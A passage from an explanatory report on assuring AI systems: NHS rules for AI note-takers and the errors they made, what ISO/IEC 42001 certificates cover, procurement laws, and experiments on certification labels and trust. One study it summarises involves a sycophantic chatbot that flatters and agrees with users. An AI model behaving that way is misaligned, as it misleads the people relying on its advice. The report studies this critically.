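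Second, the official position changed in practice, if not in law. In the second version of its guidance, NHS England had treated plain transcription as probably outside the device rules, but said that summaries written by generative AI "likely would qualify as a medical device". On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published its own guidance, with nine worked examples, and took the opposite view on summaries. Under that guidance, a product is not a device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, drafts a discharge letter, or suggests clinical codes for conditions somebody named aloud. A product becomes a device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments, or to order tests by itself.

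Whether a product is a medical device depends on its "intended purpose", which the MHRA takes from the instructions, labelling and advertising. Two of the MHRA's examples describe products that only summarise a conversation. The second is a medical device only because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". If a company promotes a feature that offers diagnostic "insights", an on-screen disclaimer will not take the product out of regulation.

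NHS England issued the third version of its guidance on the same day. York (2026), writing for a compliance consultancy, describes this as a reversal of NHS England's April 2025 position. NHS England and the MHRA told hospitals in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that "some" products for transcription and summaries are not medical devices, but that those supporting diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions are.

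The regulator treats some note-takers as medical devices, but not the ordinary kind that writes a summary for the doctor to check. Until late July 2026, listed suppliers had to hold Class I registration, the lowest class. NHS England's text is unclear on whether new applicants still need it. The revised notice of 29 July, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, still opens by requiring suppliers to hold Class I status, but its list of what they must demonstrate no longer includes it. *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a briefing from the law firm Bird & Bird, tells suppliers that they will "generally" need registration to get on the list. NHS England has not published how many listed suppliers are still registered.

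The change in July removed duties that begin after the sale. The manufacturer of a registered device must monitor how it performs and report serious incidents to the MHRA. NHS England's February notice asked for documents proving that suppliers did this, and the July list does not. Stanciuc writes that the tools sit outside a regime that would test them for safety and effectiveness before use, but that regime involves no outside test for Class I products, so the July change did not remove one. For software that can behave differently after each model update, I expect monitoring in use to matter more than a form completed before the sale.

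The Royal College of Physicians objects that note-takers select which parts of a conversation are important enough to keep, as well as transcribing it, and that this selection can influence later treatment. The college also objects to the weight given to a product's stated purpose, because regulators could treat similar products differently depending on how companies market them. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates complained that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), techUK, the technology industry's association, welcomed the clarity.

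The MHRA's reasoning depends on the clinician reviewing the note. Review is a fair safeguard against a wrong drug name, which a doctor may spot on reading the note. The college's argument is strongest on omissions, where review is a much weaker safeguard because the doctor has to remember what the patient said to notice that it is missing.

### What the list leaves to a surgery or hospital

A medical practice that wants an AI note-taker can choose from 30 listed suppliers and ask the Hub for their documents instead of writing to each company. It must then read the supplier's safety case, write its own, assess the data risks, and make sure the product connects to its patient-record system. NHS England treats that connection as essential because copying notes by hand between programs can put them in the wrong patient's file.

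These requirements still apply to a practice during a trial. NHS England allows pilots of up to four months and says that suppliers must comply during them too. Staff who want to try a tool on their own are supposed to check first that their organisation has approved it, according to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*.

Once the product is running, the practice should audit its notes, collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and confirm that the product works with different accents and with patients who have speech impairments. Doctors have to review each note before anyone relies on it. NHS England warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces. Doctors who bought the tool to save time also have a reason to read quickly.

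If a wrong note harms a patient, the practice or hospital may have to pay. NHS England calls the law on liability "largely uncharted" and says the NHS body can be liable when the supplier is not clearly responsible or lacks insurance. It recommends addressing liability in the contract. According to the July letter, contracts should also let the buyer audit the supplier, act on poor performance and control changes to what the product does, including when the supplier updates the AI model. The supplier's signed declaration goes to NHS England, so a practice should attach it to its own contract, as a city should with a FactSheet.

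As with the GovAI Coalition's registry, each buyer has to interpret the documents alone. There are only thirty safety cases, so a few clinical safety specialists could read them all once and publish their doubts. That would help a six-doctor practice far more than access to the files does. NHS England may be moving that way. It is working on a plan for "assured, standardised services", and the July letter promises a centre of excellence and national support, beginning with hospital outpatient clinics.

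### Minutes saved and mistakes found

The main British evidence for the technology is a study sponsored by NHS England and led by the innovation unit of Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The researchers evaluated one product, TORTUS, in more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine NHS sites in the city, including hospitals, GP practices, mental health services and ambulance teams. Digital Health reports that clinicians spent 23.5% more of their time in appointments interacting directly with patients, that appointments were 8.2% shorter, and that emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift.

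These gains are useful if they hold up elsewhere. For a doctor who sees 15 emergency patients in a shift, a 13.4% increase means two more. In a ten-minute GP appointment, an 8.2% saving is only about 49 seconds. NHS England claims a saving of two to three minutes per patient. At 8.2%, that would require appointments of roughly 24 to 37 minutes, unless the claim includes typing that doctors would otherwise do afterwards.

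None of those headline results concerns errors in the notes. The study came out in September 2025, four months before the list existed, and tested a product from one of the 30 suppliers now on it. It is evidence that this product saves time, but it does not show whether listed products are safer than unlisted ones.

Evidence of errors comes mainly from Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients. Its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026) combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that people chose to send in. One came from a health professional who found a misdiagnosis in the summary of their own appointment and had it corrected. Another patient wrote that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones.

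Press coverage on 31 August revealed more cases. Stanciuc describes a patient whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. The AI left out "null", and the patient was led to believe they had the damage. Another note-taker replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. A third wrote that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. A fourth omitted a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

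These cases show that clinicians can miss serious errors when they review the notes. They cannot show how often this happens, because people with a bad experience are more likely to write in and nobody knows how many notes the tools produced without trouble. Doctors who type their own notes also make mistakes, and Healthwatch says it is unclear whether the AI makes more or fewer.

Healthwatch's published findings and Stanciuc's report name no products, so it is also impossible to tell whether the errors came from listed suppliers. The figure of 27 note-takers in use may be the length of the list that summer, since the list had 19 names in January and 30 in October. If so, the figure is weak evidence of what doctors use. Even if every error came from a listed supplier, no supplier would necessarily have broken the list's terms, which set no published limit on errors.

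No before-and-after comparison appears to exist. A good study would compare error rates in notes from before and after January 2026, or compare listed with unlisted products on the same consultations. A preprint by Sebastian Fox and three colleagues indicates that the second design is quite practical. According to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), they ran 142 consultations through three commercial note-takers. In one test scenario, a clinician suggested a thumb splint but then settled on a wrist brace, and one product recorded the splint as applied. The researchers kept the products anonymous, so a buyer cannot look up which one made the error.

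Ontario is a closer parallel because its government also recommended certain note-takers to doctors. The province's auditor general examined tests of those products on two simulated consultations and found that they regularly produced wrong, incomplete or invented information, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Two consultations are too few for a reliable error rate, but they were enough to find faults in products that the government had already recommended. NHS England could run a similar test on its 30 suppliers' products, using actors and scripts.

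The poll is more informative about public trust. Respondents split almost evenly on the rollout, with 38% in support and 37% opposed, but more were strongly opposed (21%) than strongly in favour (11%). While 48% would accept a note-taker at a routine health check, only 28% would accept one when discussing mental health and 23% when discussing domestic abuse. A patient who doesn't mention abuse because of the microphone can come to harm even if the transcript is accurate.

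Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they would feel more comfortable if the health professional clearly committed to checking the note, a commitment that a supplier's paperwork cannot provide. Four-fifths wanted staff to tell them about the AI and ask for consent. Of the 2,795 people who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of any AI note-taking, though many of those appointments may not have involved any. The published results don't cover the supplier list, so it is unknown whether the list reassures anyone.

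### The National Commission's recommendations

The government set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise the MHRA. Two doctors, Alastair Denniston and Henrietta Hughes, chaired it. Its report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), appeared on 10 September 2026 with 44 recommendations. It mainly argues that regulators designed their methods for products that stay the same, whereas AI products change quickly and perform differently from place to place. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the commission's conclusion that regulation should be more proportionate, cover a product's whole life and involve the whole health system.

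The commission wants continuous monitoring of AI medical devices in real use, public access to safety information, stronger powers to protect patients, and faster access to safe products, according to the summary in the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The same day, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme for testing new ways to regulate AI devices, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*.

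The commission's criticism of one-off checks also applies to the supplier list. A company's file describes the product as it was when the company applied, and NHS England relies on the company to send in updates. NHS England says that further reviews "may be required" but sets no timetable.

However, the commission's main recommendation on monitoring may not cover most note-takers. It concerns medical devices, and six weeks before the commission reported, the MHRA had confirmed that a tool that only transcribes and summarises is not a medical device. Unless the government extends monitoring to such tools, hospitals and surgeries will have to monitor them themselves. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients in England, may provide an independent account of how well they are doing so. It is examining the use of note-takers in hospitals and expects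 to report in summer 2027, according to MedDeviceGuide.

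## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates as a condition of contract

The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet and the NHS list both rely on what suppliers write about themselves. A buyer that wants an independent assessment can ask for a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. An independent auditor must examine the company's records and talk to its staff before issuing a certificate, which nobody does for a FactSheet. The audit covers how the company manages its AI work but does not test how well its chatbot answers questions.

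ISO (2023) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

### What the standard requires

A company first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its top managers adopt an AI policy and name the people responsible for carrying it out. The company then assesses what could go wrong and decides what to do about it.

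ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023) requires an impact assessment as well as a risk assessment. The risk assessment can include dangers to the company itself, such as losing a customer after a bad mistake. The impact assessment covers consequences for individuals, groups and societies. For a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit, it should include the consequences for a tenant who misses a payment because the chatbot gave the wrong deadline.

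Next, the company chooses its controls, which are measures that change a risk. An annex to the standard lists controls to consider, on subjects such as data, testing, information for users and relations with suppliers. There are 38, according to *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), a report by Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that sells checks on AI certificates. The company doesn't have to adopt them all, but it gives its reason for including or excluding each one in a "statement of applicability".

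The remaining requirements are about maintaining the system. The company trains its staff, keeps records, monitors results and audits itself, and its managers review the system regularly. When something fails, the company has to find the cause and stop the failure from happening again.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum level of performance for AI systems. Companies set their own AI objectives, so one translation firm might aim for 98% of sentences without a serious error and another for 85%. Both could get a certificate, provided each measured its results and explained how its target fits its policy and risks. This is reasonable in a standard written for everyone from sole traders to multinationals, because no single error rate would suit both fraud detection and translation. A buyer who cares about the error rate therefore has to specify the maximum it will accept.

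### The audit and the yearly visits

Certification begins with a two-stage audit, according to *ISO 42001 explained* by the certifier DQS. In the first stage, the auditors mostly read documents and judge whether the company is ready. In the second, they look for evidence that people do what the documents describe. They might pick one complaint about a chatbot's answer and follow it through the records to see who investigated, what they changed and whether anybody checked the fix.

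Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training and credentials. A surveillance audit is usually shorter than the original audit and covers only part of the system. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certificate in November 2024 and reported that it completed its first surveillance audit a year later "with no findings". This means the auditors found nothing to correct in how AWS manages the services concerned, but AWS's announcement doesn't include error rates for those services.

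Audits are a year apart, so a supplier could replace the LLM underlying its product the week after the auditors leave, and they would not look at the change until their next visit. Even then, they would mainly check whether the supplier had followed its own procedure for changes, because they have little else to check the change against. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* acknowledges that no widely adopted standard fully covers whether a model performs consistently after retraining or a change of technology, and calls this "an open challenge".

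### Rules for the certifiers

A certificate is worth little if the auditors don't understand AI or depend too much on the client's money. ISO and the IEC addressed this in a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the companies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems (ISO, 2025). Accreditors can use it to judge whether a certifier is competent.

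The final draft, which gives a good idea of the rules, required certifiers to define the knowledge their auditors need for each technical area. One of its examples is natural language processing, the field behind chatbots and translation. A certifier could use a team, so no single auditor had to know everything. Certifiers could not sell their clients advice on AI management, information security or data protection. They also could not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection".

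The draft also required certifiers to carry insurance or an equivalent. According to a note, this covers damage that arises when a certified organisation breaches its duties under ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability. A town whose chatbot gives residents bad advice should therefore not expect the certifier's insurer to pay. It needs a liability clause in its contract with the supplier.

ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard it supports. Certifiers were already issuing certificates by then, and accreditors had to judge those certifiers against more general rules. Tesseract Academy dates the first accreditation by ANAB, an American accreditor, to September 2024. AWS's accredited certificate also predates ISO/IEC 42006. Early certificates still have some value, and their holders have faced at least one surveillance audit since. A three-year certificate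 from early 2025 runs until early 2028, so buyers will keep seeing early certificates for some time.

### A valid certificate and a bad chatbot

Suppose a town wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about council tax. A fictional supplier, TownTalk, has a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the design and support of its chatbots.

TownTalk identifies wrong answers as a danger in its risk assessment. It sets a target of 85% correct answers and tests the chatbot on 200 questions in English. The chatbot answers 172 correctly, or 86%. TownTalk's managers review the result and approve the release, and the company plans to add tests in Spanish next year. An auditor who reviews these records finds a policy, an assessment, a target, a measurement and a plan to improve, so TownTalk keeps its certificate.

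If residents ask 1,000 questions a month and the test was representative, about 140 of the answers will be wrong. Spanish speakers may get worse answers, but nobody has checked. An auditor might well ask why the company left Spanish until next year, but could accept its explanation. There has been no fraud, and the auditor hasn't been careless. The audit examined whether TownTalk manages its AI in the way the standard requires, but the town wanted to know whether the chatbot was good enough for its residents.

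The certificate can also cover a part of the company that doesn't make the product being sold. The standard's definition of "organization" includes part of a company, and the AIQI Consortium confirms that a single department can qualify. TownTalk might have obtained its certificate for the team that builds its document scanner and then shown it in its chatbot brochure. The consortium also says that a new firm may be able to get certified before it is fully operational if it can show suitable policies and procedures. Such a firm would have no record of how its product performs with real users.

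In November 2024 the scope of the AWS certificate was four services, including Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text, but not Amazon's translation service. If a small company builds a council-meeting transcriber on Amazon Transcribe, the certificate covers only AWS's management of that service. The small company may have added its own summaries, stored the recordings badly or never tested the product on local accents. AI CERTs lists Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic among the other holders, so many small suppliers can truthfully advertise that a certified company made the model inside their product.

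Certifying the product itself would mean testing its output against requirements. ISO allows this, and a product certifier can avoid repeating checks by reusing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of a wider scheme. The obstacle is still the lack of agreed requirements. The AIQI Consortium mentions work on standards for evaluating language systems, including ways to detect hallucinations, but much of it is still in draft.

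### What to check on a certificate

A buyer without AI specialists can still catch most of the problems in these examples, because the checks are mainly clerical.

| Check | Where to look | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Certificate | It belongs to the maker of the underlying model |
| Scope | Certificate | It leaves out the product on offer or the team that runs it |
| Accreditation | The certifier's accreditation schedule | The certifier's accreditation covers only other standards, such as ISO 9001 |
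| Controls | Statement of applicability | The supplier excluded testing, monitoring or incident reporting |
| Dates | Certificate and latest surveillance result | It expires during the contract, or a yearly audit is overdue |

Accreditation is the easiest of these to get wrong. Accreditors approve certifiers for particular standards, so a certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, may not be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Tesseract Academy, a consultancy, recommends asking when the certifier was accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 and comparing that date with the certificate's. It also reports that in August 2026 the public register of UKAS, Britain's accreditor, contained no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, nine months after the certifier BSI announced a UKAS accreditation for it. The consultancy has an interest in making certificates look hard to check. Still, a buyer who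 finds nothing in a register should ask the certifier for its accreditation schedule before concluding that the claim is false.

The statement of applicability takes more judgement to assess. A supplier can have a good reason to exclude a control, for example because it trains no models of its own. But if a chatbot company has excluded testing, the buyer should ask why. The certificate does not show which controls a supplier excluded, and suppliers may call the statement confidential, so a buyer who wants to see it should make it a mandatory part of the bid.

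If the certificate is only a selection criterion, it could lapse a month after the award without the supplier breaching the contract. Certifiers can also suspend or withdraw a certificate or reduce its scope, and the contents list of the published ISO/IEC 42006, ISO (2025), has a section on all three. A contract clause can require the supplier to keep the certificate valid for the product being bought and to report any such change within, say, ten days. The clause should also set out the consequences, such as a deadline for regaining the certificate and a right to end the contract.

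### Laws and tenders that reward certificates

Much of the evidence that buyers now demand ISO/IEC 42001 comes from companies that profit from the demand. AI CERTs writes that cloud customers ask for proof of compliance before they take on a supplier, and that a certificate helps suppliers stand out in competitive procurement. These claims are plausible, since large companies have asked for security certificates for years, but a count of tenders that require the certificate would be stronger evidence.

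In the European Union, the duty to accept equivalents of a certificate comes from Article 62 of the 2014 procurement directive. Buyers have to recognise equivalent certificates from other member states, and they have to consider other evidence if a bidder could not get the certificate in time through no fault of its own and can show that its measures meet the required standard. A tender could respect this by asking for "an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope includes the product offered, or equivalent evidence". The words about scope do most of the work, because without them TownTalk's document-scanner certificate would pass. (ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, but that alone does not make a certificate proof of compliance with the EU's AI Act.)

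Dubai went further in 2025 with the Dubai AI Seal, a mark for AI companies from the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence. At the launch, the centre announced that the emirate's government bodies would work only with AI companies that held the seal. AI companies therefore need it to win government contracts there, whereas they need an ISO certificate only when a buyer asks for one. The seal is mainly about the company, and it sorts holders into tiers using business facts such as their activities and AI staff. Those facts may help a department avoid a firm that has simply added "AI" to its name, but they are little help in judging how often a chatbot gets a visa question wrong. The rule also gives suppliers a strong reason to get the seal whether or not it improves anything, so a rise in the number of holders would not be evidence of safer products.

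Under Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, companies should try to have "high-impact" AI verified or certified before they offer it. Public bodies that want to use such AI must give priority consideration to products and services that have passed verification or certification. Article 35 creates a similar preference for products whose makers have carried out an impact assessment. An agency has to consider these products first but doesn't have to buy them, so a small supplier with no certificate still has a chance.

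The Korean preference is closer to what a buyer wants, because the law refers to certified products and services, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation. The preference's effect depends on what the certifiers test. It applies only to high-impact AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. A chatbot that helps decide who gets a public benefit could qualify, but one that tells residents their bin collection days almost certainly would not. Many of the language tools that small public bodies buy probably fall outside the rule.

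### A standard for the buyer

IEEE 3119-2025 is written for the buyer rather than the supplier, and sets out a process for public bodies that buy AI or automated decision systems. It comes from the IEEE, an association of engineers that also writes technical standards. The buyer defines the problem, evaluates the supplier, evaluates the product, negotiates the contract and then monitors how the supplier carries it out. The standard is voluntary and is meant to be used alongside a government's existing purchasing rules.

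Under IEEE 3119, evaluating the supplier and evaluating the product are separate steps, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is mostly relevant to the first. A town following the standard could accept TownTalk's certificate as evidence that the company is well organised, but would still have to test whether the chatbot can answer questions about council tax. It could then use the test results to negotiate a minimum score that the supplier has to maintain.

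The weakness of IEEE 3119 is that the buyer has to do the work. A certificate appeals to a small town because someone else has done the auditing, while a process standard gives its overworked purchasing officer more tasks. A town that can't follow all of IEEE 3119 should probably keep the first step and the product evaluation, either of which might have stopped New York's chatbot.

### How many certificates there are, and what they cost

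ISO's yearly survey of certificates first included ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) lists more than 3.28 million valid accredited certificates at the end of 2025 across all the standards in the survey. The three largest standards, for quality (ISO 9001), environmental management (ISO 14001) and safety at work (ISO 45001), account for about 2.95 million. The remaining 330,000 or so are spread across ISO/IEC 42001 and other standards, some of them much older, so AI certificates are still a small part of the total.

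BSI, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits, reports from its own research that 26% of organisations are "taking steps to align" with the standard. That could mean anything from buying a copy to booking an audit. A bidder that describes itself as "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" is self-certifying, and a buyer should treat the statement like any other supplier claim.

The text of the standard costs 225 Swiss francs. The audit costs far more, and certifiers such as DQS quote a price for each client. To set the length of the audit under ISO/IEC 42006, certifiers start with the number of people who work on the company's AI. According to the AIQI Consortium, size, complexity and experience with other standards also affect the length. A ten-person firm should therefore get a shorter audit than a multinational.

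In addition to the audit days, the AIQI Consortium warns, a company must spend "substantial time" on preparation and documents. Companies that already have ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001 can reuse much of that work, because the standards share a structure. Companies with neither, including many start-ups, may have to set up regular reviews and formal risk management from scratch.

Requiring a certificate hits small firms harder, as a hypothetical example shows. If certification costs €30,000 in fees and staff time over three years, a firm with annual sales of €500,000 spends 2% of its revenue on it over that period. A firm with a hundred times the sales could pay five times as much and still spend only 0.1%. The small firm may recover the money if many customers ask for the certificate, but if only one town does, the firm will probably skip the tender.

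For most small purchases, I would not make an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate a condition of bidding. A town could accept it as one form of evidence about the supplier and put every bidder's product through the same test, whether or not the bidder is certified. The case for a mandatory certificate is stronger for a large system that affects people's benefits or medical care, because the buyer will depend for years on how the supplier handles updates and incidents, which a test before the purchase can't show.

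### Whether certified suppliers have safer systems

No published study appears to link ISO/IEC 42001 certification to safer AI systems. Nobody seems to have compared the error rates of certified and uncertified chatbots, or counted incidents at the same companies before and after certification. This is not surprising, since the standard is only three years old, but a buyer who pays extra for a certificate is relying on a theory that certification makes AI safer.

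The theory has some appeal. A company that has to assess the impact of its transcription tool may discover that it is inaccurate for people with speech impairments. One that has to find the cause of each failure may fix a problem that it would otherwise have left alone. Tomei and colleagues argue that certification also gives companies a reason to improve their practices, because they usually publish their certificates and want to win the trust of customers, investors and regulators. That incentive is weaker if a company can get the same certificate with an 85% target as with a 98% one.

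DNV's *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance* claims that a well-run management system will "ensure integrity, privacy and ethical use of data". Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* promises independent verification that a company has "effective processes" for governing AI responsibly. Both companies sell the certificate, and neither supports its claim with error rates from certified products. Elsewhere in the same paper, DNV more carefully calls the standard a "process governance tool", a much smaller claim that I think is right.

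A simple comparison could mislead. If chatbots from certified companies made fewer mistakes, the reason might be that richer and better-organised companies are more likely to apply for certification. Researchers had the same difficulty with ISO 9001 and ISO 14001. A better study would give the same few hundred questions to chatbots from companies about to seek certification and from similar companies that were not applying, then repeat the test a year later. Public buyers could supply much of the data if they tested every bid in the same way and recorded which bidders held a certificate.

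## Experiments on certification labels and trust in AI

Nobody has yet shown that certificates make AI systems safer, but researchers have run quite a few experiments on whether they make people trust AI more. A label raised trust by a wide margin in some experiments and made no measurable difference in others. Most of the experiments used imaginary products, so they can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

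### Labels that raised trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 in Switzerland, a sample that matched the census on age and gender. They used a real label, the Digital Trust Label, from a foundation called the Swiss Digital Initiative. To get it, a company must pass an outside audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

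Each respondent picked one low-stakes use of AI (music suggestions, route planning or price comparison) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval). They rated how much they would trust each system, from 0 to 100. Then they read about the label and rated the same two systems again, knowing that both had received it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes systems and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8.4 points for high-stakes systems and 4.6 points for low-stakes ones.

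The researchers conclude that labels have a larger effect when the stakes are high. That looks right for willingness to use AI, but less so for trust. The average rise in trust, divided by the spread of individual changes, is practically the same at high stakes (9.12 / 17.92 = 0.51) and low stakes (6.57 / 13.26 = 0.50).

All participants also rated the systems first without the label and then with it. This made it easy to guess what the researchers were testing, and some participants may have raised their second rating to please them. The foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample but had no part in the analysis.

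de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the guessing problem by showing the label to some people and not to others. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob screened the applications. They then answered questions, on seven-point scales, about whether the system was competent, whether it was honest and meant well, and whether they would use such systems. The researchers ran three studies. The second added a more detailed label, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. The third added a music recommender as a low-stakes case.

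This table shows how many points each label added, compared with no label:

| Study | Label | Seen as competent | Seen as well-meaning | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 128 people, recruited through social media | Simple | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 2: 232 people, recruited the same way | Simple | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| 2: same study | Detailed | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| 3: 846 people, nearly all in the UK | Detailed | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

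Every effect is positive, but the sizes vary a lot. The simple label's effect was about twice as large in the second study as in the first, although both used the same imaginary product. The detailed label raised perceived competence less than a third as much in the third study as in the second. The third study is the best guide because its sample was the largest and resembled the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Even its 0.79-point effect is about two-thirds of a standard deviation (the usual spread of people's answers), which is substantial for a small picture and a paragraph of text.

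Some of that gap may come from what the researchers told the comparison group in the third study. They told those participants that the system "has not received a certification label", which probably made it look worse than a system with no mention of labels. People rarely get such a notice in real life.

The third study also tested how a label on one system affects its competitors. Each participant rated a second system that had no label. People who had seen a label on the other system rated the unlabelled one 3.92 for competence, against 4.21 from people who had seen no label, and were less willing to use it. Small suppliers that can't afford a certificate could therefore lose trust when a rival gets one, even if their product is just as good.

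### Seals that changed little

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues tested certification seals in a preregistered online experiment (*In seal we trust?*, 2024). The seals generally had no effect on trust in the AI system, but they did increase it among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and to choose how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest. One group got an AI adviser with no assurance. A second got one with a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars. A third got one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, and a fourth got a certified human adviser.

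On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.16 for the plain AI adviser, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the proven one. On average, people invested €51,673 with the plain adviser, €54,454 with the certified one and €56,020 with the proven one. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54 for the money). The median investment was €65,000 with the proven adviser and €50,000 with the other two, but a test suited to such uneven data also found no reliable difference. People invested an average of €59,696 with the human adviser.

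Participants who got the proven adviser felt they understood their adviser better than those who got the plain one did. This is slightly worrying, because most people cannot understand a proof of this kind.

The wording of the certificate may have affected the results. Tausch and colleagues told participants that TÜV's check covered standards and work processes and "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Participants in *Beyond Black Boxes* read that experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI, so an honest description of one would be closer to the TÜV text. If the wording explains the difference in results, buyers who understand what the certificate covers should be less impressed by it.

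A single word can change some of people's opinions of AI, even without an audit behind it. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for car AI that used either "trustworthy" or "reliable". The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change how people judged three specific scenarios, but it made them think the technology was easier to use and more benevolent.

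The alternative to a certification seal is often an explanation of how the system reached its answer. *Explained or Certified?* (Szymczyk, Szczuka and colleagues, 2025) examines how the two affect users' trust and understanding. Users given an explanation must judge for themselves whether the reasoning is sound, while a seal lets them rely on an inspector to do so. For a town clerk with no AI training, the seal is more practical, provided the inspector checked the right thing.

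### Why the results conflict

One likely reason is who issues the label. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) reports two conjoint experiments with 203 Germans, who compared options that differed in several features at once so that researchers could work out how much each feature mattered. The certifying organisation mattered most. How often it repeated the check and which criteria it used had a moderate effect, and self-certification had almost none. The Swiss respondents had similar preferences, with 49% wanting the government to award labels, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company.

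This suggests that suppliers' signed declarations do little to reassure patients about England's AI note-takers, though the NHS name on the list might. Kahdan and colleagues also found that people trusted a certificate for the application itself more than one for the company's management system when the use was high-risk, but preferred the management-system certificate when it was low-risk. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management systems, is therefore a poor match for what people want in high-risk uses.

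Who issues a certificate doesn't fully explain its effect, however. A certificate from TÜV, a familiar name in Germany, had no detectable effect, while one from an unnamed foundation had a large effect in *Beyond Black Boxes*.

Another proposed reason is how trustworthy the system already seems. In Tausch and colleagues' account of this "trust tipping point", a label raises trust in a system people doubt but adds nothing once trust passes a certain level. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) describe the same theory differently in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, with labels working best on moderately trustworthy systems and losing their effect at both extremes.

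Neither version fits the results very well. Trust in the plain robo-adviser was 3.16 out of 5, just over the midpoint, and trust in the high-stakes systems in Switzerland also started near the midpoint, yet the label raised trust in only one of the two cases. In the third study by de Almeida and colleagues, people thought the job-screening system was less competent than the music recommender, but the label helped both about equally.

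Results may also depend on whether researchers ask about trust or observe it. The clearest evidence comes from warnings rather than certificates. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a dilemma from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to flatter and agree with its user. Some saw a label warning them about this. The warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, but had little effect on how far people went along with its advice. A label saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on either.

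A city that surveyed its residents after adding such a warning would find slightly lower trust and might conclude that the warning had protected them. New York's disclaimers could have had the same weakness.

The robo-adviser experiment was designed to get closer to behaviour, but the €100,000 was imaginary, so participants had no money to lose by choosing carelessly. The results do suggest that questionnaires are informative. People who reported more trust also handed over more money, and differences in trust accounted for about 24% of the variation in the amounts. The certificate did not reliably change either reported trust or the amount handed over.

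### A market with bad AI systems

Participants in these experiments mostly judged one system at a time, but buyers usually have to choose among several, some of which are bad. If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they may avoid the good ones or end up with the bad ones. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a defective car.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market of this kind in *When Life Gives You AI*. Participants did three types of task, one of which was deciding whether a hotel review was fake. In each of the ten rounds where AI was available, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems.

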